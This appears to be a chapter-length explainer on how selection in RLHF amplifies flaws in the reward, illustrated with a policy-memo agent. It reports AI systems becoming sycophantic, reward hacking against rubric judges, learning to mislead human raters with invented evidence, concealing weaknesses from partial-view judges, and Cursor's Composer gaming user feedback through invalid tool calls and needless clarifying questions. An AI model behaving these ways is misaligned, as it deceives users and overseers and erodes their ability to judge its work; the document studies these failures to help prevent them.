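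### What noise takes away

Animal breeders use a simple formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how much of a selected advantage will last:

R = h² × S.

S is how far the selected parents are above the herd's average, and R is how far their offspring are above it. The heritability h² is the share of the variation among parents that passes to their offspring. If a cow gave a lot of milk because she had the best pasture, her daughters will not inherit that advantage.

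When editors score versions of an agent, luck comes from which questions they happened to use and how strict they felt that day. The reliability of the score takes the place of h²:

reliability = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a formula of the same form for reward models whose errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality.

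Suppose the editors score 16 equally promising versions with a reliability of 0.4. On average, the highest-scoring version will be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Of that lead, 0.4 × 1.77 = 0.71 is real, and the other 1.06 is luck that will disappear when the editors score new memos from the winner. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

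| Candidates | Movement in bits, at most | Winner's apparent lead | Real lead at reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 4.58 | 2.34 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 8.53 | 3.24 | 1.30 |

Selecting the best of 1,000 candidates instead of the best of 16 takes more than 60 times as much work. It less than doubles the winner's real lead over the average candidate, but it can move the agent more than three times as far from where it started.

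Editors can also reduce the noise by reading more memos from each version. Suppose they have time to score 64 memos, and one memo measures its version's quality with a reliability of 0.4. If they read one memo from each of 64 versions, the winner's true quality is on average 1.48 standard deviations (of true quality) above the mean. The average is 1.56 with two memos from each of 32 versions, 1.51 with four from each of 16, and 1.31 with eight from each of eight. The editors do best by trying many versions but reading at least two memos from each.

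### Selection raises every trait that goes with the score

Random noise weakens selection, but it does not push the agent in any particular direction. Bias does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the push. Let g be any measurable trait of an output, such as its length, or 1 if it flatters the reader and 0 if it does not. Their Theorem 1 states that moving to the KL-regularised optimum changes the average of g by

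Cov(g, exp(βr)) / (average of exp(βr)),

where r is the reward, and the covariance and the average both run over the agent's outputs before selection. The trait becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high values of exp(βr), whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let w be exp(βr) divided by its average, so that w averages 1. Selection multiplies each output's probability by w, so the new average of g is the old average of g × w. The change is therefore

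average of (g × w) − (average of g) × (average of w),

which is the definition of the covariance between g and w.

Evolutionary biologists know this formula as part of the Price equation, named after George Price. In the form that Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses, it reads

change in the average trait = Cov(w, trait) + average of (w × change in the trait from parent to offspring).

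Here w is relative fitness, the frequency of a type's descendants divided by the type's earlier frequency. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (Frank, 2017) shows that relative fitness always averages 1, because frequencies add up to 1. A biologist who counts offspring instead has to divide by the average number of offspring to get w. In Theorem 1, exp(βr) corresponds to the number of offspring, so its average appears in the denominator.

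Editors don't alter finished memos by choosing among them, so the second term of Price's equation is zero in this case. The term becomes nonzero when a new model copies the chosen memos imperfectly or when people's preferences change during selection.

The breeder's equation follows from the first term. Suppose w depends only on the score, and expected quality is linear in the score with slope h². Then Cov(w, quality) = h² × Cov(w, score), and Cov(w, score) is the rise in the average score, S.

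In the best-of-N version of the theorem, the weight w is N × U^(N − 1), where U is the share of the agent's outputs that score no higher than the one being weighted. With N = 16, a median memo gets a weight of 0.0005, a memo at the 90th percentile gets 3.3, and the best memo gets 16. The top-scoring fifth of memos gets 97% of the total weight, so the result depends almost entirely on which traits are common among them.

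To see how quickly a small bias adds up, suppose that a councillor asks for a memo and writes, "Since the charge will obviously empty the shops…" The evidence does not support this, but 30% of the agent's drafts accept it. When editors compare an accepting draft with a correcting one, they pick the accepting one 60% of the time, or 1.5 to 1, perhaps because it reads as more responsive. With β = 1, exp(βr) is 1.5 for accepting drafts if correcting drafts get 1. One round then works out as follows:

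- The average of exp(βr) is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15.
- The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105.
- The share of accepting drafts rises by 0.105 / 1.15 = 0.09, from 30% to 39%.

Five such rounds multiply the odds by 1.5⁵ = 7.6 and raise the share to 76%. A single round with β = 5 has the same effect. After ten rounds, the share is 96%, although the editors' preference was never stronger than 60 to 40. A round changes the share more when the agent's behaviour is more mixed at the start. If only 1% of drafts had accepted the councillor's assumption, one round would have added half a percentage point.

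### From biased choices to a sycophantic agent

Accepting a false assumption because the reader holds it is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues trace how sycophancy passes from people's choices into an agent. A later section covers the best-known case, a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

They measure bias using mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. The bias is the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. For a single pair, the log-odds are 0 if 50% of people prefer the agreeing answer and 0.41 if 60% do. They prove that if people's choices fit the comparison formula, a reward model trained on unlimited data gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones, and the gap exactly equals the bias.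 If the choices don't fit the formula, the gap is still positive as long as the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

The average log-odds can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the time. Suppose an agreeing memo wins 65% of the time in four-fifths of the pairs. In the rest, the councillor's assumption is absurd, and the agreeing memo wins only 5% of the time. Agreeing memos win 53% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are

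0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94 = −0.09,

so their average reward is lower.

The average gap determines the direction of change only under weak selection. Under stronger selection, the direction depends on the average of exp(βr) in each group, and the effect of a few very high or very low rewards on this average changes as β grows. In the example, agreeing memos become slightly rarer if β is below about 0.1. At β = 1, their odds rise by a factor of 1.5, because how badly the absurd memos score barely affects the average of exp(βr). A developer who tested only a small amount of training would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

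Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

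Some of the measured gap may come from style. The model wrote the agreeing answers when instructed to support the user and the correcting answers when instructed to be accurate, so the two groups probably also differed in tone. The reward models may have rewarded the encouraging tone more than the agreement. But the gap did predict the direction of change in answers written without those instructions.

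The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop the increase. Developers would subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

(1/β) × log(average of exp(βr) for agreeing answers / average of exp(βr) for correcting answers),

or zero if this is negative. For the councillor's memo with β = 1, it is log 1.5 = 0.41, which keeps the share of accepting drafts at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the agents that are no more sycophantic than the original, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the agent that ordinary training would have produced.

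They have not tested the penalty. It requires a detector that can tell when an answer endorses a false belief, and training may produce answers that endorse the belief without setting off the detector. The penalty also leaves the original 30% in place. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers. If so, a simpler precaution is available: the institute could have an editor who did not frame the question compare the memos.

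### When a higher score means worse work

As selection on a reward model's score gets stronger, people's approval of the results often rises and then falls, while the score keeps climbing. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Approval would not fall if independent noise were the reward model's only flaw, because selecting harder would then always help a little.

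Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the curve carefully. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected outputs with the small models, and checked the results with the large one. For best-of-N, the large model's score changed by

d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. They fitted the formula on values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (a − b × log d).

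The best-of-N formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If 16 candidates were the best number for the memo agent, the formula implies that choosing among about 4,200 would be no better than publishing the first draft.

Gao and colleagues attribute the term a partly to noise, which makes quality rise more slowly than the score, and the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. A reward model trained on short answers may learn that longer ones are better and give its highest scores to answers far too long to be useful. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the best result, though this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the agent much further from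 its starting point than best-of-N did for the same gain, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and similar newer methods. Correcting for length did not eliminate it.

Scoring answers against a list of criteria does not prevent reward hacking either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the reward was the share of criteria that a model judge marked as met in each medical or scientific answer. Three stronger models checked the marks. With a weak judge, the trained model's score on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This decline was not visible in the training reward. Early in training, all three stronger models rejected 39%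 of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met in medical answers, and this share later rose to 65%. With a judge that agreed with the stronger models 92% of the time, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the test score kept rising.

A judge can apply a list of criteria well and still reward bad answers if the list is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three strong models to compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the better judge. When given the criteria, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the criteria they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the reward was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. An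 institute that rewards memos for mentioning costs, objections and affected groups could end up with long memos that mention everything and get some of it wrong. No people compared the answers, but the three models had agreed with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

Varying the criteria slows the decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. When they kept all the criteria, a stronger judge's score for a science model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Leaving out half the criteria raised the final score to about 53%, but stopping near step 200 would have given a far better result.

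The training score is also a poor guide to which training method is better. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to unreliable rewards. Compared with standard training, this method scored lower with the training judge (0.549 versus 0.564) but higher with an independent judge.

### What fresh judgments can repair

As in the Pong experiment, a reward model trained on the old agent's outputs may misjudge the new agent's, and fresh comparisons can correct this. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and training the agent. A larger reward model made the comparisons in place of people. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the larger model's shrank in each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation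 remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting from the original agent each time gave the best results. Continuing to train the latest agent gave the worst. Once an agent had over-optimised badly, better reward models often failed to repair it, partly because its outputs had become too similar to offer much choice. Restarting takes more computing time but no extra human judgments, so it suits an institute whose scarcest resource is its editors.

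The formula from Gao and colleagues also implies diminishing returns from adding rounds. If a total distance d is split across k rounds, fresh judgments add b × d × log k to the result, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Fresh judgments do not remove a bias that the editors share, such as their 60% preference for memos that accept the councillor's assumption.

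### A rule for choosing N or β, and for stopping

Khalaf and colleagues prove that as N grows, true quality changes direction at most once. If it rises and then falls, it does not rise again. Their method, HedgeTune, finds the peak from one set of outputs that have both a reward score and a trustworthy judgment. The institute could apply the same idea to its memos:

1. The agent writes several hundred memos without selection, and the reward model scores them all.
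2. Editors rate a random sample without seeing the scores, and mark traits that worry them, such as accepting a false assumption.
3. For each candidate N, someone averages the editors' ratings, giving each memo the weight N × U^(N − 1). For each candidate β, the weight is exp(βr) divided by its average.
4. The institute chooses the N or β with the highest average rating, as long as no marked trait exceeds a limit set in advance. If two settings are about equal, it takes the weaker one.

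Under the councillor's assumption, a 50% limit on accepting drafts would rule out any β above about 2.1, regardless of the ratings.

Estimates for large N need many ratings, because nearly all the weight falls on a few memos. With 100 rated memos, the estimate for N = 16 is about as precise as a plain average of 12 ratings, and the estimate for N = 64 about as precise as an average of three. Editors can read extra memos from the top of the score range, as long as the calculation reduces those memos' weights to match. If they cannot rate enough memos to tell whether N = 64 is better than N = 16, the institute should not go beyond 16.

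A softer rule can reduce the damage from a few greatly overrated outputs. Soft best-of-N picks among the N candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), so the top scorer does not always win. Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen β avoided the decline in their experiments. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit for robots, with no single β working best for both safety and success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that averaging several reward models also reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it.

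The estimate for β covers only the kinds of memos the agent already writes, and training can produce new kinds, so the institute also needs a rule for when to stop training. It should save a copy of the agent at regular intervals and have a stronger judge from a different model family compare each copy's memos with the previous copy's. If the reward keeps rising but the judge no longer prefers the newer memos, editors should compare the memos themselves. If the editors don't prefer the newer memos either, the institute should stop training and go back to the best saved copy.

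If a strong judge is too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no judge. The agent writes answers with the list of criteria in its prompt, and the developers measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the list. As long as training teaches the agent to meet the criteria, this probability rises relative to the probability with the list. With weak judges, the relative probability stopped rising within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. The signal cannot detect anything the criteria leave out.

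After stopping, the editors should also compare memos from the best saved copy, including some with very high scores, because the reward model is most likely to be wrong there. The institute can then add these comparisons to the old ones, retrain the reward model, and start again from the original agent with a newly chosen β. If the editors see no improvement after a new round, more comparisons of the same kind are unlikely to help. They would do better to read the highest-scoring memos for faults that none of the criteria mention.

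## When judges cannot tell good work from bad

Reading the highest-scoring memos for faults works only if editors can recognise the faults. Suppose a memo says that a congestion charge cut shop takings by a tenth, but the study it cites counted pedestrians. An editor with 20 minutes to review it may well approve it. She still wants accurate memos, but the agent learns from her mistaken approval.

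### How selection favours persuasive errors

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs the judge approves. Suppose half of the memo agent's drafts are sound, 40% contain plain errors and 10% contain persuasive ones. Editors approve 80% of the sound drafts, 30% of the plainly wrong ones and 70% of the persuasively wrong ones. Each new version learns to reproduce the mix of drafts the editors approved, as in curated retraining.

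| Rounds | Sound | Plain errors | Persuasive errors | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 38% |
| 1 | 68% | 20% | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | 85% | 4% | 11% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 68% |

The agent has improved a lot, but the editors now stop only 32% of its wrong drafts, down from 62%, because it no longer makes most of the errors they were good at catching.

The results are worse if editors approve persuasive errors more often than sound work. This could happen because an accurate memo sometimes has to include the caveat that the evidence is thin, while a wrong one can sound certain throughout. If editors approve 90% of persuasive errors, their overall approval keeps rising, but the share of sound drafts peaks at 75% after three rounds, then falls to 61% after ten and 32% after twenty.

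### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tests for this effect in real people, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, a model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's unit tests. Problems have 34 tests on average.

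The researchers used RLHF to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

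People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. For the reading task, 35 people (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges were paid more for correct verdicts.

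| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The often-quoted rises of 24% on QuALITY and 18% on APPS are thus percentage points. Training the models raised people's approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the models were right. Laziness does not explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

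The raters' explanations showed that some had accepted wrong answers because of statistics or quotations that the model had invented. The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was often irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and their fallacies subtler. The trained model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. One passed four such tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The programs also contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and were harder to read, so raters relied more on testing.

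When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from training itself. The study did not vary the time limits or the raters' skill, and the raters judged only whether answers were right or wrong.

### A flaw in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and reran part of its training. They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model was never given the story. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by arguing better. In their reruns, it settled on one letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

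They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, the reward hacking still disappeared but accuracy stayed near chance. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut off, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

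Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check long sources. That describes some judges fairly but is a poor description of a developer who wants the model to answer correctly, and the paper had presented its setup as standard practice.

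Nobody has rerun the human part of the study, in which raters did approve those wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns to persuade when it cannot learn to be right, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same result. The memo agent would be in the same position on a question that its sources cannot settle. Suppose 80% of its drafts on such questions contain plain errors, 20% contain persuasive errors and none are sound. After three rounds, the editors' approval would rise from 38% to 60%, but there would still be no sound memos. The institute should keep such questions out of training, or make sure that editors reward the answer "the sources do not settle this".

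### Judges who see only part of the work

Wen and colleagues' raters could at least read the whole answer. Most of what an agent does, such as searching, reading and discarding sources, happens where its judge never looks. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an agent in that case. Their judge sees part of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever she expects to be better. With unlimited comparisons, training then maximises how good the work looks to her, J_obs, instead of how good it is, J. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

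J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

When the agent that looks best to the judge is not the best agent, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best agent, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, she must overestimate this agent more than the best one, which they call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification, or both. Either can happen without any intention to deceive.

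In deceptive inflation, faults stay hidden. Suppose a memo on solid evidence is worth 8 to the editors, one that admits a weakness in its evidence is worth 5, and one that conceals the same weakness is worth 2. An editor who reads a memo with no admitted weakness can't tell whether it is worth 8 or 2. If she thinks a share p of such memos conceal a weakness, she values each at 8 − 6p. That is more than 5 whenever p is below one half, so an editor this trusting teaches the agent to conceal weaknesses.

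Overjustification means that the agent shows off its effort in a way that makes its work less useful. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole one-hour meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. Suppose that checking every quotation raises a memo's value from 4 to 8, and that adding a two-page log of the checks lowers the value by 1 because of the extra reading. If an editor thinks that only a share q of memos without a log have been checked, she values them at 4 + 4q. She prefers the memo with the log, worth 7, whenever q is below three-quarters. So a suspicious editor gets logs that she would rather not read, and becoming more suspicious doesn't prevent concealment unless she can also check.

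The judge's choices may not contain enough information for developers to correct for what she cannot see. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can switch off the error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether the messages are on or off, so developers can learn only an average value for the two cases from her feedback. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A learner that was given the judge's beliefs found it in three of the four, one of them by luck.

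People can be very poor at judging from finished text how the work was done. In a small study, *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to tell from text alone whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to work. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant responses.

### Errors that raters share

Judges who can see all of the work still make mistakes, often the same ones. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

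Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' condition while they work could cause another shared error. Raters who read about abuse and self-harm for weeks, under pressure to work fast, might begin to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone advice. If this affects a fraction f of judgments and raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer in those judgments by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher than the alternative, and selection with β = 5 then multiplies its odds by 1.8.

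Hiring more people to work under the same conditions does not change the shift. It also adds less certainty than hiring the same number of independent raters would. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much certainty as 48 independent raters.

All of this is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and the numbers above are illustrative. The proposed audit would check whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after many distressing prompts, and whether they shift together when the raters' rules or workload change. It would also test whether trained models have become more comforting on prompts about loss or crisis than on neutral ones, since a general preference for warmth would affect both. It would count against the hypothesis if preferences stayed stable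 after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the rating rules. The institute could run a crude version by logging the time of every judgment and having raters repeat some of the morning's pairs at the end of a long day.

### More time, more expertise and more evidence

In the first memo example, lowering the approval rate for persuasive errors from 70% to 50% would cut their share after five rounds from 9% to 2%. Raising it to 80% would increase their share to 17%. Any aid to judging therefore has to help judges when the agent is wrong. Raising a judge's average accuracy is not enough, because a judge can become more accurate just by agreeing more often with an agent that is usually right.

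There is surprisingly little evidence that the obvious remedy, giving judges more time, works. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. An editor given an extra hour to check a memo may spend it finding support for the memo's claims.

Experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos. Experts who reviewed the ratings caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The study gives no comparison with amateurs. The memo agent probably needs an expert who already knows the traffic studies and would notice that one of them counted pedestrians.

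Giving judges the evidence behind an output has more support. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. People did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%), so sending them only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing them the checker's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. This evidence helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but displaying the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence led people to rely on it too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their judgments worse.

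In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with a model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. The model looked much better when measured against those labels than against labels from unaided people. An improvement loop that, to save time, asks editors to approve a model judge's scores would have the same problem.

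The clearest success comes from a task where each point can be checked against documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. An assistant that supplied citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by over 25%. Memo editors could expect similar help with quotations and figures, but they can't look up whether a memo's recommendation is wise.

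### Critiques and smaller questions

A critic model gives the judge a list of possible faults. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, OpenAI's bug-finding model, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform the model alone. A critic is still useful if the alternative is an unaided person, but the final verdict then depends on which faults the critic misses.

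*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of helping people answer the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The first showed people the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where their accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

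The second kind of help was to split each question into about nine smaller ones and give people the ones the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on QuALITY and fell by 41.7 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Each figure comes from only a few questions, so its size means little. On three tests of spotting deception, splitting made no difference because the model wrote questions about the wrong thing. Given a conversation about gardening, it wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An editor who splits up a memo should therefore write the questions herself and include at least one about the whole memo, such as whether it leaves out the consideration that should decide the matter.

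### Debate

A critic only attacks an answer, while in a debate two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Recchia and colleagues tested a simple related method, showing people a model's arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. People did no better overall, but they did better when the model's own answer was wrong, which is when the memo editors need help.

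*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. After reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants picked the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. With a single adviser, assigned to argue for either the true or the false side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the same contrast for claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%.

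An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor when guessing gives 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate before voting added no further improvement, so editors who judge the same memo should vote before they talk. Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

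In all these experiments, the outputs did not adapt to the help the judge received. In an improvement loop, the agent trains against the assisted judge and may learn to fool it too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as judge. One model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, and the judge read the criticism before ruling. Without a critic, the reward rose while the accuracy of the solutions fell. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

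The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but cut short some explanations that might have helped. No comparable experiment has used human judges. If the institute adds a critic to its own loop, it should limit the critic's length and regularly give it memos that an expert has already found sound. If editors begin rejecting those memos, the critic has learned to persuade them without finding real faults.

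## Training on feedback from real users

The raters in those experiments did not need the work they judged. Suppose the institute now opens the memo agent to councillors, who ask it questions because they have to vote on something. They click thumbs up or down, complain, copy a paragraph into a speech, or give up and leave. These reactions cost the institute almost nothing and come from the people the agent is meant to serve. But because the agent talks to the councillors, it can learn to get good reactions from them without doing good work, which researchers call feedback gaming.

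### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of people using it in the company's code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026. Each cycle produces a new checkpoint, meaning a saved set of weights:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint's work, over billions of tokens of use.
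2. Software turns the responses into rewards. Daily Dose of DS, a machine learning publication, gives as examples whether the user kept a suggested edit and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of fixed tests, which can reveal serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor had already used the approach for Tab, its code-completion model, which the company says handles over 400 million requests a day.

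The speed keeps the data on-policy, meaning that people reacted to the work of the same model that is being trained. Feedback on old behaviour may not cover the current version's faults, as in the Pong experiment. Jackson and colleagues add that the reward is noisy even with fresh data, and that old data increases the risk of over-optimisation.

Meta measured the benefit of recent data while developing a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with its latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. Among people who used the characters at all, the first copy got 10.6% more engagement. Reward models also became less accurate quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that batch,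 but only 57.2% in the October batch.

Cursor ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. The improved version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures also resemble the training rewards, so the test mainly confirms that training improved the behavior it rewarded. The improved version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

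### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid low rewards without writing better code. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer began issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training had presumably made valid calls less likely when they led to failure but had never done the same for invalid ones, so invalid calls became relatively more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

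The second exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1, and a question earns 0. An edit with probability p of being good then earns 2p − 1 on average, so asking a question earns more reward whenever p is below one half. Asking is sensible when the request is ambiguous, but a pointless question earns as much as a useful one. Composer asked more and more questions, and its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 for each question would make editing the better choice at any p above 0.4.

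*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that Meta trained partly to earn heart reactions from users. The resulting models ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often. Nie and colleagues suggest a reason: users often skip the thumbs-up when a model asks for clarification and click it when they get a concrete answer. A memo agent rewarded only for a thumbs-up on finished memos could similarly learn not to ask which district a councillor represents.

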